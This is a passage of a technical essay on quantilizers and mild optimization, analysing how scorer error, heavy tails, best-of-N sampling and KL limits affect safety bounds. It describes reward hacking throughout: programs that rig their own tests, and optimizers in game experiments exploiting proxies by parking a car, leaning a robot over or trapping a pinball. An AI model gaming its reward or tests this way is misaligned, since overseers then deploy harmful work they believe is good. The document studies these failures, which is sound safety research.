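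None of these results contradicts the bound with k, which holds however far true quality is above or below the score. In the last example, k is at least 1,000, because the program with the hidden loss has a base probability of 0.001 and an overestimate of a million. The net figure does not show this. When L = 5, a company that knew its average overestimate was 0.2 could still count on 3 points from the quantilizer, more than the maximizer's 2.

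Which assumption is reasonable depends on the task. For the upload service, the company can probably put a limit on how much better a program might be than its rating. For a system that acts on its own in the world, ordinary actions may have large effects, good and bad, that nobody has traced, so assuming no limits seems more realistic. Designers would then need evidence about the losses alone.

### What the optimality theorem maximizes

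Taylor's optimality theorem also applies to the scorer's error. If a strategy multiplies some action's probability by t, an adversary can put the entire average overestimate k on that action, making the penalty t × k. Among strategies that never multiply a probability by more than 1/p, the quantilizer has the highest mean score and therefore the highest guarantee.

This is also why the quantilizer randomizes. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, asks why the system shouldn't always take the action at the 95th percentile. If that action has a base probability of 0.001, always taking it multiplies its probability by 1,000, which lowers the guarantee by 200 points when k = 0.2.

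The theorem assumes one kind of knowledge about the error. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* finds that a quantilizer is always optimal when the designers know a limit on the average distance between score and true quality. Under the paper's own measure, based on how much probability a model assigns to the true value, the best policy sometimes also excludes the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy. Huang and colleagues, who limit the squared error, derive a policy that favors a response more the further its score lies above a threshold.

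A designer with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility would have no reason to quantilize. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, the write-up of a 2023 research project, points out that maximizing expected utility is always optimal given such beliefs, but that the result can be very sensitive to the beliefs the agent starts with. The reason to use a quantilizer is that the designer doesn't trust those beliefs.

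The theorem also doesn't make the score worth maximizing. If a reward model rates programs only by how short they are, the quantilizer is optimal for shortness, and its expected harm is still at most 2.0.

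## How scorer error reduces the quality of what is selected

The company's cost ceiling is the same whether the hundred shortest programs are better or worse on average than the whole thousand. The floors on true quality that use k or ε allow for the worst arrangement of errors. An exact formula gives the actual gain over imitation for any particular scorer.

### The gain over imitation

Let K(a) be 1 if the filter keeps action a and 0 if it drops it. (For an action that straddles the cut, K is the share of its probability that survives.) K averages p under the base distribution, and S(a) = K(a) × B(a)/p, so the average true quality of the selected actions is E_B[K × V]/p. The imitator's average is E_B[V]. The difference between them is

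E_S[V] − E_B[V] = (E_B[K × V] − p × E_B[V])/p = Cov_B(K, V)/p

The covariance Cov_B(K, V) is positive when the kept actions have higher average quality than the base distribution, zero when the averages are equal, and negative when the kept actions have lower average quality. The gain also equals 1 − p times the average quality of the kept actions minus that of the dropped actions, or (1 − p) × (kept average − dropped average). If quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 10 and the scorer is perfect, the top tenth averages 9.5 and the rest average 4.5, so the gain is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points.

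Since K is almost always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is at most √(p(1 − p)). The size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so neither the gain nor the loss can exceed √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations of V. This limit is 3 standard deviations at p = 0.1 and about 10 at p = 0.01. A smaller p therefore increases both the possible benefit from a good scorer and the possible harm from a bad one.

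The formula for cost is the same, with c in place of V, and the two covariances can have different signs. For example, short programs might be easier to maintain on average, so the model that favors them would improve quality, but the two shortest programs are short because they skip a security check.

### Errors at the cutoff and errors in the order

The score enters the formula only through K, so a scoring error that moves no action across the cut does not change the average quality of what the quantilizer selects.

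Suppose the reward model identifies the best hundred programs correctly but ranks them in reverse. The quantilizer still draws from the same hundred with equal probability, so the average is still 9.5. Scrambling the order of the 900 dropped programs also changes nothing, and neither does any rescaling that preserves the order, such as squaring positive scores. A model that gave 10 to the best hundred and 0 to everything else would work perfectly for this purpose, even though its scores would be poor estimates of how good each program is.

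Errors that move a program across the cut lower the average quality of the programs kept. If the model keeps a program of quality 4 in place of one of quality 9, the average over 100 programs falls by 5/100, or 0.05 points. At p = 0.01 only ten programs are kept, so the same mistake lowers the average by 0.5 points. Swapping two programs of nearly equal quality, one just above the proper cut and one just below, barely changes the average.

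The quantilizer is also less sensitive than a maximizer to a single bad mistake. Suppose the model ranks the worst program first, pushing a program of quality 9 out of the set the quantilizer samples from. The maximizer's quality drops from 10 to 0, while the quantilizer's expected quality drops from 9.5 to 9.41.

Common measures of a scorer's accuracy count every error, including those that don't affect the quality of what is selected, so a scorer can score well on these measures despite making the few errors that do. For example, a scorer might rank 990 programs in perfect order but put the ten worst above them all. The correlation between its ranking and the true one is 0.94. At p = 0.1, the ten bad programs make up a tenth of the selection, and the average quality is 8.6. At p = 0.01, they make up all of it, and the average is 0.05, compared with 5 for imitation.

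### Normally distributed scores

If the errors have no such pattern, the designers can learn much more from a correlation. Suppose that score and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. An action that scores z standard deviations above the mean score then has an expected true quality ρz standard deviations above the mean quality. The average gain in true quality, in standard deviations, is therefore ρ times the mean of z among the kept actions. For the top fraction p, that mean is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff divided by p, which gives 1.755 for the top tenth, 2.665 for the top hundredth and 3.367 for the top thousandth.

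The gains below are in standard deviations of true quality.

| Kept fraction p | Cost ceiling, as a multiple of base cost | Gain at any ρ | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.755ρ | 1.58 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.665ρ | 2.40 | 1.33 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.367ρ | 3.03 | 1.68 | 0 | −1.01 |

Each tenfold cut in p multiplies the cost ceiling by ten but adds less than one standard deviation of quality, even with a perfect scorer. With ρ = 0.5, going from the top tenth to the top hundredth adds about 0.46 standard deviations, and going on to the top thousandth adds 0.35. If true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the first of these steps improves quality by 0.9 of a point and raises the company's ceiling from 2 units of harm per deployment to 20. That is a poor trade unless the company has other reasons to think the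 scorer screens out harm.

The worst-case floors of Liu, Sun and Zheng are far lower than the normal model's values for the same correlations. The normal model is more favorable because it assumes that score and quality are related in the same way at the top of the ranking as elsewhere.

When ρ is zero, the kept programs are in effect a random sample, as with the model that rates only the spelling in the comments. The company gets the quality of plain imitation and a cost ceiling ten times as high. (Outside the normal case, a zero correlation doesn't guarantee a zero gain, because quality might rise with the score up to some point and then fall.)

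A negative ρ makes the quantilizer's output worse in quality than its demonstrators'. This could happen if a reward model rates elaborate code highly but plain code is better for the engineers who maintain it. Tightening the filter then lowers quality further, since it removes the plain programs first. A company that knew the sign was negative could reverse the ranking. If it doesn't know, it loses quality, but its expected harm stays within the same ceiling as with an accurate scorer.

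### Rare, very large errors

The normal model assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as those of city sizes or insurance claims, have many more extreme values than a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how much difference heavy tails make. In most of their cases, the score is the true goal plus an independent error, and selection keeps the top fraction by score, as a quantilizer does.

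Their setup gives the following averages for programs whose true quality runs evenly from 0 to 10.

| Error in the score | Correlation of score and quality | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.50 | 9.95 | 10.00 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.94 | 9.14 | 9.53 | 9.65 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.94 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Power law | 0.96 | 9.21 | 8.47 | 7.17 |

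With the power law, an error exceeds x points with probability 1/x³ for any x of at least 1, so one program in a thousand is overrated by 10 points or more. Of the three imperfect scorers, this one has the highest correlation and does best at p = 0.1, but it does by far the worst at p = 0.001.

This happens because quality has less effect on a program's chance of passing as the cutoff rises. If the cutoff is 11, a program of quality 10 needs an error of at least 1, and a worthless program needs an error of at least 11. Under the power law, the good program is 1,331 times as likely to pass. If the cutoff is 110, the good program needs an error of at least 100 and the worthless one needs at least 110, so the good program is only 1.3 times as likely to pass. Almost every program that passes this higher cutoff does so because of a very large error, and quality hardly affects which programs get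 one. As p shrinks toward zero, the average quality of the selected programs returns to 5, which is what imitation would give.

An exponential error is an in-between case. Each extra point of luck is less likely by the same factor, however high the cutoff already is. Once the cutoff passes 10, the ratio of good to poor programs among those selected stays fixed, and so does their average quality. The company could go from the top tenth to the top thousandth and gain nothing, while its cost bound rose a hundredfold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. They call the law strong when further selection does harm.

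*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. It mainly studies a different safeguard, a penalty for moving away from a base model, but two of its theorems cover random draws from everything above a score threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality above the threshold returns to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and true quality has no upper limit, average quality above the threshold grows without limit.

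Scorer error that is independent of quality can eliminate the gain but can't make it negative. A better program is then always at least as likely to pass the cut as a worse one, so the covariance between K and V is never negative. A quantilizer can do worse than imitation only if the errors depend on quality.

Actions often get large overestimates because they are bad, as when a program rigs its own tests. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error has a heavier tail the worse the action is. The error still has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so a designer who checked only those two figures would not notice the problem. Yet the average true quality of the selected actions falls without limit as p shrinks.

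They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the user has already seen. The measure used to choose among versions of the system assumed too little drift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539.Here, choosing the single top version of 100,000 is maximization. They present the simulation as suggestive only.

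Their practical advice is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1), which is 48 percent for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent for 0.99. This seems too strict, because the calculation uses a variance of 1 for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, when the variance is actually 1/12. In the power-law example above, the company would keep about 30 percent under this rule, but average quality peaks when it keeps 7 or 8 percent.

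There is little evidence on whether learned reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and, with the larger model, also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores of the written texts looked roughly normally distributed, but the larger model's scores on random strings were harder to classify.

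They then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the chat model's probability of writing it was around e^(−1,340). A quantilizer with that chat model as its base distribution would almost never draw it. This is mildly reassuring, but they measured scores rather than errors, and they doubt that error and quality are independent in practice.

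### Keeping too much and keeping too little

Suppose 5 of the thousand programs rig their tests and score 10 but have a true quality of 1. Another 95 are excellent, with a score and true quality of 9. The remaining 900 are ordinary, with 5 for both.

| Kept fraction p | Programs kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.36 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 5.72 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 8.60 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5.00 |
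| 0.005 | 5 | 1.00 |

At p = 0.5 the filter lets in 400 ordinary programs, which dilute most of the benefit of the excellent ones. At p = 0.01 half of the kept programs are rigged, and the result is worse than imitation. The scorer is the same in every row, so both failures come from the designers' poor choice of p and don't show that the scorer is useless.

For some scorers, though, no value of p improves on imitation. If the 95 excellent programs didn't exist and 100 programs were rigged, only the rigged programs would score well, so any filter would lower average quality. Imitation would give an average of 4.6, and the top tenth would give 1.

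Tightening the filter by slightly lowering p removes the actions at the cutoff. This raises the average quality of the kept actions if the removed ones are worse than that average, and lowers it if they are better. At p = 0.5, the programs at the cutoff have a quality of 5 and the average is 5.72, so lowering p raises the average. At p = 0.1, the programs just inside the cutoff have a quality of 9 and the average is 8.6, so lowering p reduces it.

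The company can check this by having engineers assess some programs near the cutoff and some from the whole kept group. It can estimate the overall gain by having them assess 100 programs drawn from S and 100 drawn from B, then taking the difference in average quality. If quality varies about as much in both groups, the standard error is about 0.14 standard deviations of quality. This takes far less work than the 10,000 assessments needed for a useful estimate of k, because the company is measuring the quality of what it would deploy rather than a worst case. But with this sample the company will usually miss a disaster that affects one kept program in a thousand.

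One proposed remedy for rigged programs is to discard the highest-scoring programs. In the example, discarding the top 0.5 percent and keeping the next 9.5 percent gives an average quality of 9. The cost bound barely changes, because the programs kept still make up nearly a tenth of the base distribution.

This works well here because we know exactly where the rigged programs are. With the power-law error from the earlier table, skipping the top 1 percent and keeping the next 10 percent raises the average only from 9.21 to 9.26. With the normal error, it lowers the average from 9.14 to 9.06, because the highest scores then belong to the best programs. A designer who knew the distributions of quality and error could work out which score predicts the best true quality and always take an action with that score, but that would mean relying on the designer's beliefs, which quantilizing is meant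 to avoid.

### Early experiments with quantilizers

Quantilizers have had few direct tests. The earlier analysis, in Everitt and colleagues' 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels, covered agents that make many decisions in a world where they can always return to any state they have left. In the example of 1,000 states, suppose that the 5 false states display the full reward of 1 but give none, and the next 95 display their true reward of 0.9. A maximizer settles in a false state and earns nothing, while a quantilizer that picks its state at random from the top hundred earns 0.855 on average.

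Carey tested quantilizers on three modified video games in 2019. In each game, the proxy reward differed from the true one in a way that an optimizer could exploit.

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill as fast as possible. The proxy rewarded being far to the right at each moment, and the data were 901 games that the experimenter played.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay upright and travel forward. The proxy was how far it leaned forward.
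- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce forever. The data were 380 games from an existing collection of human play.

The paper gives a total of 3,835 recorded runs for Hopper, but the two players' contributions, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735. It also gives the range of p as 0.125 to 0.5 in its description of methods, but reports results for p values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The difference in p matters more because the paper's best result is at 0.01.

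The optimizers gamed all three proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizers in every game.

The quantilizers did less well against imitation. In Hopper, those with a larger p did about as well as the imitator, and the one with p = 0.01 clearly beat it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

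The Hopper result fits the covariance formula. Among human players, runs with more forward lean tended to be better, so selecting for lean also selected for skill, even though a robot trained only to lean falls over. In Mountain Car the correlation may have been negative, because a player who lingers on the right scores higher on the proxy than one who finishes immediately. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

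Video Pinball is the only one of the three games for which Carey's theory gives a guarantee, because the hidden part of its reward can only be a penalty. Yet lowering p there did not clearly raise even the proxy score. One likely reason is that the top hundredth of 380 games is about four games, which is very little data for training a neural network to play from images. If the network fails to copy the selected games, its scores are little evidence of whether the scorer selected the right ones. With five training runs per quantilizer and three small games, these results are best read as a first demonstration that quantilizers avoid the worst gaming.

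### Choosing the best of N responses

There is much more evidence on best-of-N sampling, a close relative of the quantilizer. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. An OpenAI post on the method's mathematics describes it as roughly taking the top 1/N of the distribution. In the example with five rigged programs, best-of-10 returns a rigged one 4.9 percent of the time, and a quantilizer with p = 0.1 does so 5 percent of the time.

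Within the top group, best-of-N favors the highest scores, while a quantilizer does not use the ranking. Errors in that ranking therefore affect best-of-N but not the quantilizer, so results for one method apply only approximately to the other.

Moderate selection helps when the reward model is decent. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing websites, even best-of-4 significantly improved human preferences, and best-of-64 did better than a version trained with reinforcement learning.

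As N grows, quality often rises and then falls, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes as a common trend. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and decline from the start. It also states a theorem that the curve never has more than one turning point. As worded, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which can't be right. For a counterexample, suppose the responses between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the score are good, the top 0.1 percent are also good, and the rest are bad. The chance of returning a good response is then 30 percent for N = 1, 39 percent for N = 2, 12 percent for N = 10 and 63 percent for N = 1,000. Designers who find one peak in their tests therefore can't assume that quality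 will only fall as N grows further.

The benefit of selection depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses to each prompt and compared four reward models at N = 8,192. The figures below are percentage changes in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini, the language model that wrote the responses. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MATH contains harder problems, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

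| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | −5.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 7.6 | 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 25.4 | 41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 16.2 | 21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K, 4 for MATH and 6 for MMLU, so the weakest reward model clearly reduced accuracy only on GSM8K. Accuracy there rose at first as N grew and then fell, so a smaller N would have avoided the loss. The three larger reward models still improved accuracy when selection could make a response up to 8,192 times as likely as before.

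Huang and colleagues also tested their own, more cautious threshold-based policy. With the weakest reward model, it gained 0.9 percent on GSM8K, where best-of-N lost 5.6 percent. With the strongest, it gained 12.4 percent, slightly less than best-of-N. Many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the rise and fall in accuracy as N grows, for tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. This depends mostly on which group has the higher average score when N is small, and on which group produces more extreme scores when N is large. If both groups have normally distributed scores, and right answers score higher on average but wrong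 ones vary more, accuracy first improves and eventually collapses.

A quantilizer can do worse than imitation if it selects from too small a top fraction. Suppose 30 percent of answers are right, and scores are normally distributed among both right and wrong answers. Right answers have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Right answers then make up 74 percent of the top tenth by score, 72 percent of the top hundredth and 60 percent of the top thousandth. Their share falls to 30 percent, the same as under imitation, at about the top one in 32,000, and is lower for smaller fractions. This reversal doesn't require heavy tails, only errors that vary more for wrong answers than for right ones.

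This condition seems to be common. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. In 71 percent of the cases they tabulated, right answers had a higher average score than wrong answers, but the scores of wrong answers were more spread out.

Overall accuracy nevertheless kept rising over the range they tested. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 33.5 percent at N = 32 to 39.5 percent at N = 8,192. For many problems, accuracy presumably starts to fall only at a larger N than anyone would use. But on the subset of problems where selection backfired, accuracy with the same reward model rose from 15.7 percent at N = 32 to 16.2 percent at N = 256, then fell to 4.9 percent at N = 8,192.

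The researchers chose that subset because accuracy falls there, so the fall is expected. Its size is also partly due to the simulation, which drew up to 8,192 responses from a pool of 10,000. With that many draws, success on a problem mostly depends on whether the few highest-scoring responses in the pool are correct. The subset does show that average accuracy over many problems can rise even when selection sharply lowers accuracy on some of them.

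The proposed remedy is to estimate the turning point for each problem from the scores alone, without knowing which answers are right, and to stop sampling there. With the same reward model at N = 8,192, this raised accuracy on the affected problems from 4.9 to 8.6 percent, still well below the 15.7 percent that best-of-32 achieved on them. It left overall accuracy almost unchanged and reduced computation by 28 percent. A quantilizer's designer could likewise choose p separately for each kind of task.

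## Filtering methods that do and do not keep the bound

To find the top tenth of a base distribution exactly, a quantilizer needs the probability of every action. A system that can only draw samples from B can instead draw N of them, rank them by score and return one of the best k at random. This multiplies no action's probability by more than N/k. Each sample is action a with probability B(a), and the system returns any given sample with probability at most 1/k, whatever the scores are. With N samples,

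P(a) ≤ N × B(a) × 1/k

Best-of-N is the case k = 1, so its cap is N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, when no two scores are equal, the probability that best-of-N returns a is exactly F^N − (F − B(a))^N, where F is the base probability of scoring no higher than a. If the scorer ranks the company's two dangerous programs first, best-of-10 deploys one of them 1.98 percent of the time, for an expected cost of 1.98, just under the ceiling of 2.0.

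The argument covers any rule that returns one of N fresh draws, since no rule can return a sample with probability above 1. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes one such rule, which picks a draw at random but gives higher-scoring draws a greater chance. It also has a cap of N.

Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with p = 0.1 both multiply an action's probability by at most 10, but they distribute the extra probability differently. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action in the top tenth by 10. Best-of-10 multiplies the probability of the very best action by nearly 10, but that of an action at the 90th percentile by only about 3.9. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average score is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for best-of-10 and 1.755 for the quantilizer.

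When a company applies several filters in a row, the caps multiply. If it trains a model on the top tenth of its programs and then deploys the best of 16 that the model writes, the combined cap is 10 × 16 = 160. The ceiling on expected cost rises from 2 units to 32, even if the model copies its training data perfectly.

### An absolute score cutoff

Some systems keep every action whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. The quantilizing agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* does this, using a threshold that the designer sets. Each kept action still has probability B(a)/p, but the scorer now determines p, the share of the base distribution that passes the threshold.

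Suppose the company sets the cutoff at 8 because 100 of its thousand programs score higher. It later retrains the reward model, which becomes stricter, so only four programs pass, including both dangerous ones. The expected cost is now 50. The 1/p bound still holds, since p is 0.004 and 0.2/0.004 = 50, but the company thought its ceiling was 2. A hostile scorer could pass only one program, which would turn the system into a maximizer.

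A scorer that passes too many programs is safer than one that passes too few. If 600 programs pass, the cap is only 1.67, but the company loses most of the benefit of selection. The designers also have to decide what happens when nothing passes. A random draw from B is a safe fallback, but choosing the highest-scoring action would bring back maximization.

The company can fix this by measuring p. It can draw programs from B, run the scorer on them and count how many pass, without asking an engineer to judge any of them. If 100 out of 1,000 draws pass, the company can be 95 percent confident that p is at least about 0.085, which puts the cap at no more than 12. If 10 out of 100 pass, it can be equally confident that p is at least 0.055, which puts the cap at about 18. It has to repeat the count whenever the reward model or the base distribution changes.

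Setting the cutoff from a sample doesn't entirely remove the problem. Suppose the company scores 100 programs and uses the tenth-highest score as its cutoff from then on. The true share of programs above that cutoff, p, will sometimes be less than a tenth, which makes the cap, 1/p, greater than 10. If the scorer produces no ties, the average of 1/p over all the samples the company might have drawn is 100/9, or about 11.1. (The general formula is m/(k − 1) when the cutoff is the k-th highest of m scores.) If the cutoff is the single highest score, the average is infinite. The company can avoid this by drawing a new batch of N programs for each decision and returning one of the top k, because the cap is then exactly N/k.

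### Pooling demonstrations from different situations

The probability cap applies to actions within one situation, but training sets usually mix many situations. Suppose the company has recordings of 10,000 coding jobs, 9,000 routine and 1,000 that involve recovering a corrupted database. It ranks all 10,000 together and keeps the top 1,000, which are 999 routine jobs and one recovery. The filter keeps 10 percent of the recordings overall, but 11.1 percent of the routine jobs and 0.1 percent of the recoveries.

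The cap of ten holds for the pool as a whole. The surviving recovery made up 1 in 10,000 of the original recordings and makes up 1 in 1,000 of the filtered ones. But one in ten customer jobs is still a recovery, and the trained model has only one example of how to do it. If the programmer in that example wiped the backups, a faithful copy will wipe them in every recovery, though this happened in only one of the 1,000 original recoveries.

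If the harm is 100 units, the expected cost per job rises from 0.01 to 10. Applying the 1/p bound to the pool would have given a maximum of 0.1.

Within a situation x, the cap is 1/p(x), where p(x) is the fraction of that situation's demonstrations that the filter keeps. How the scorer grades recoveries relative to routine jobs therefore affects the safety guarantee, even if it ranks the jobs within each group correctly. The fractions kept can differ widely even when both groups have the same average score. If both groups' scores are normally distributed around that average, but the recovery scores have 0.4 times the standard deviation of the routine scores, keeping the top tenth of the pool again keeps about 11.1 percent of routine jobs and 0.1 percent of recoveries.

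When the filter keeps no demonstrations at all for a situation, there is no cap, because the model has to extrapolate from other situations.

A straightforward fix is to rank the recoveries only against each other and keep the top tenth, which restores the cap of ten for recoveries as a group. The problem can recur within a group, for instance if recoveries of one unusual type of database score badly. For language models, best-of-N avoids the problem because its cap of N applies to each prompt separately.

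An easier repair is to add back a random 1 percent of the demonstrations that the filter dropped. This adds about ten ordinary recoveries to the one that survived, so p(x) rises to about 1.1 percent and the cap falls from 1,000 to about 91. A faithful copy would wipe the backups in about one recovery out of eleven. The amplification is still large, but the company doesn't need to know which groups its filter drops too often.

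### Exponential weighting by score

Instead of dropping actions, a system can reweight all of them:

S(a) = B(a) × e^(U(a)/λ) / Z

Here λ controls how strongly the score counts, and Z is the average of e^(U/λ) over the base distribution, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This formula matters because of how developers train language models. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, they typically subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference model. Beirami and colleagues give the exact solution of this problem for the usual penalty, and it is exponential weighting. (Actual training only approximates the solution.)

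The largest ratio S(a)/B(a) is e^(U_max/λ)/Z, which depends on the scale of the scores and on outliers. With λ = 1, if a reward model gives 999 programs a score of 5 and one program a score of 10, the outlier's probability rises from 0.1 percent to 12.9 percent, a factor of 129. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the probability to 95.7 percent. A quantilizer with p = 0.1 would select this program 1 percent of the time in both cases.

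If all scores lie within a range of R points, the ratio can't exceed e^(R/λ). For a scale from 0 to 10 with λ = 1, that limit is about 22,000. To guarantee a cap of ten for every scorer on this scale, the designers would need λ to be at least 10/ln 10, or about 4.34, which makes the selection weak. With λ = 4.34 and scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average score after weighting is 6.8, compared with 9.5 for the top tenth. If the scores have no limit, as with a normal distribution, the ratio may have no maximum.

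Soft best-of-n applies the exponential weights to n fresh draws, which gives most of the effect of full weighting and keeps a cap. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the method's output approaches the fully weighted distribution as n grows, with a gap of order 1/n. The cap is also n, so a very close match requires a large cap and therefore a weak guarantee.

### Limits on average divergence

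Developers can also adjust the penalty so that the trained model stays within a set distance of the reference model. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(S‖B) = Σ S(a) × ln(S(a)/B(a))

This is the average, over the actions the system takes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. For a quantilizer with p = 0.1, no ratio exceeds 10, so the KL divergence is at most ln 10, or about 2.3. Best-of-10 uses less. Beirami and colleagues prove that its divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10. (Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact.)

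A system with a KL divergence of at most ln 10 can be less safe than the quantilizer. The divergence limits an average of logarithms, and a rare action can become vastly more likely without changing that average much.

Suppose a harmful event has probability q under B and we want to raise it to s as cheaply as possible. The cheapest way is to multiply every action in the event by the same factor and shrink all the others by a common factor. The divergence is then

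s × ln(s/q) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))

For q equal to one in a million and s = 0.203, the first term is about 2.48 and the second is about −0.18, so they add up to ln 10. The event can therefore reach a probability of about 20 percent within the budget, compared with at most one in 100,000 under the quantilizer.

| Base probability of the event | Highest probability under a quantilizer with p = 0.1 | Highest probability under a KL budget of ln 10 |
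|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 43% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 13% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 9.5% |

Rarity gives little protection under the KL budget because q enters only through its logarithm. The one-in-a-trillion program that tampers with its tests could add about 95,000 units to the expected cost under this budget, compared with at most one hundred-thousandth of a unit under a quantilizer.

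Tightening the budget is not a practical way to restore the guarantee, because it leaves almost no room to improve the score. To hold the one-in-a-million event to one in 100,000, the designers would need a budget of about 0.000014. With normally distributed scores, a divergence of D raises the average score by at most √(2D) standard deviations, so this budget allows an improvement of at most about 0.005 standard deviations.

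The worst case requires a bad scorer that rates the harmful event far above everything else. With normal scores, a budget of ln 10 raises the average score by 2.15 standard deviations, compared with 1.755 for the quantilizer. The top millionth of actions by score then has a probability of about 0.5 percent, which is much less than 20 percent but still around 460 times the quantilizer's limit. The lower figure holds only if the scores are normal.

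The problem is worse when scores under the base model are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They pick a very high score t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. Suppose scores follow the earlier power law, exceeding x with probability 1/x³. Scores above 1,000 then have a base probability of one in a billion. Raising that to 0.5 percent adds more than 5 points to the average and produces a KL divergence of 0.07. With t at a million, the policy can still add more than 5 points with a divergence of only 0.00014. If no output's probability could rise more than tenfold, scores above 1,000 would contribute at most 0.000015 points.

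Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this runaway inflation. It doesn't prevent the 20 percent case, which needs only a scorer that gives 1 to the harmful event and 0 to everything else. They also checked how much reward a KL-limited model would gain by writing their own highest-scoring text. The chat model is so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A model trained on that reward would gain more by using its divergence budget on other text. But a budget of ln 10 would still allow the text to appear about 0.17 percent of the time, and the model could write it that often if the reward for it were large enough.

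### Other ways to measure the distance

Limiting total variation distance protects less than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance measures how much probability a policy shifts from some actions to others, so a limit of 1 percent lets the policy take any action 1 percent of the time, including one that the base policy would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) prefers KL because an outcome that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible under any policy with finite KL divergence from it.

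Forward KL swaps the two distributions in the KL formula, so it averages over the base model's actions and gives a rare event little weight. Raising such an event to probability s produces a divergence of roughly −ln(1 − s), so a budget of ln 10 allows the event to reach 90 percent, however rare it was. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint, never exceeds ln 2, so a budget of ln 10 allows any distribution. These calculations agree with *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which finds forward KL "vulnerable to excessive rewards" and Jensen–Shannon extremely so.

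Rényi divergences offer more protection. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

(1/(α − 1)) × ln E_S[(S(a)/B(a))^(α − 1)]

As α falls to 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is what the probability cap restricts. In between, large ratios count for more as α rises. If the divergence is at most ln 10, the average inside the logarithm is at most 10^(α − 1). An event that goes from q to s contributes at least s × (s/q)^(α − 1) to that average, so

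s ≤ (10q)^(1 − 1/α)

For an event with a base probability of one in a million, this gives the following limits, alongside the KL result.

| Order α, with a budget of ln 10 | Upper limit on the event's probability | Multiple of its base probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 20% | 203,000 |
| 2 | 0.32% | 3,200 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.0032% | 32 |
| Infinite (probability cap) | 0.001% | 10 |

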